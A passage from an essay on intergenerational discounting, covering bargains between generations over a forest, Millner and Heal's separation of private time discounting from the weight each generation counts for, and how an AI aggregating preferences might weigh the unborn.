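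Generations overlap, so they can also make deals. Suppose the old own a forest. They can cut it down, which is worth 10 units to them, or leave it to the young, for whom it will be worth 15. The young can provide care that is worth 12 units to the old and leaves the young 8 units worse off. If the old leave the forest in return for care, they get 12 units instead of 10, and the young get 7 instead of nothing. Neither generation has to value the other's welfare, and nobody has to decide how much each generation's welfare matters.

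When the young grow old, they can make the same deal with the next generation. The prospect of that deal adds to the forest's value for them, so a chain of bargains can protect people whom the first owners will never meet. But it doesn't protect anyone from buried waste that will leak in 300 years if the danger doesn't lower the price of anything people trade before then. The terms also depend on who has power. The old could insist on care that requires the young to give up almost 15 units, and people not yet born have nothing to offer.

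A bargain also needs enforcement, because the old could accept the care and then cut down the forest anyway. Jackson and Yariv observe that their theorem covers choices reached through bargaining, and that a group in which several people have a say may need ways to commit itself. An AI could enforce the deal and even negotiate for the unborn. But someone would first have to decide how much bargaining power to give the unborn, which is much the same as deciding how much weight they should have.

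### Weighting years and weighting people

A person's discount function concerns what she wants, while a rule for weighting generations concerns how much each person counts, though both use numbers that shrink with time. Millner and Heal separate the two in their formula for the welfare of all generations. They apply each person's private discount factor to the years of that person's own life, counted from birth. A separate weight determines how much the person's whole life counts, and it need not depend on anyone's discounting.

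Suppose Anna is born in 2000 and Ben in 2100, and neither of them discounts. A government could still give people 1 per cent less weight for each year later they are born, so that Ben would count about 0.37 times as much as Anna. It would then choose 1 unit for Anna over 2 units for Ben. But it would value Anna's unit equally whether she got it at twenty or at seventy, because she does.

Suppose that Anna and Ben both discount their own later years by 10 per cent a year, and the government gives everyone equal weight. The government will prefer to give Anna a treat at twenty rather than at seventy, but it will value a treat for Ben at twenty as much as one for Anna at twenty, even though Ben's comes a century later.

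A society can discount between generations even if none of its members discounts. It might do so to spare early generations from enormous sacrifices, as Arrow wanted, or to keep a total over an endless future finite. Public institutions already discount independently of their officials' preferences, since the fixed schedules that Webb studies bind officials who might not have chosen them.

The two kinds of discounting are easy to confuse because people also have opinions about how much later generations should matter. A woman may spend all her savings by the age of thirty and still think that people born in 2200 should count as much as she does. An AI that inferred her view of future generations from her spending would be mistaken.

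If an AI does take account of such opinions, it may count some people twice. Grandchildren, for example, would have weight of their own and additional weight through their grandmother's concern for them. Feng and Ke mention economists who would leave such concern out. Millner and Heal also leave it out of their formula, but they admit that this is paternalistic if people enjoy looking forward to their descendants' wellbeing. CEV could hardly leave it out, since what people want includes what they want for one another. Even if everyone, after reflection, stopped preferring to have things sooner, the AI would still need to know how much say to give the unborn, and the living might disagree about that.
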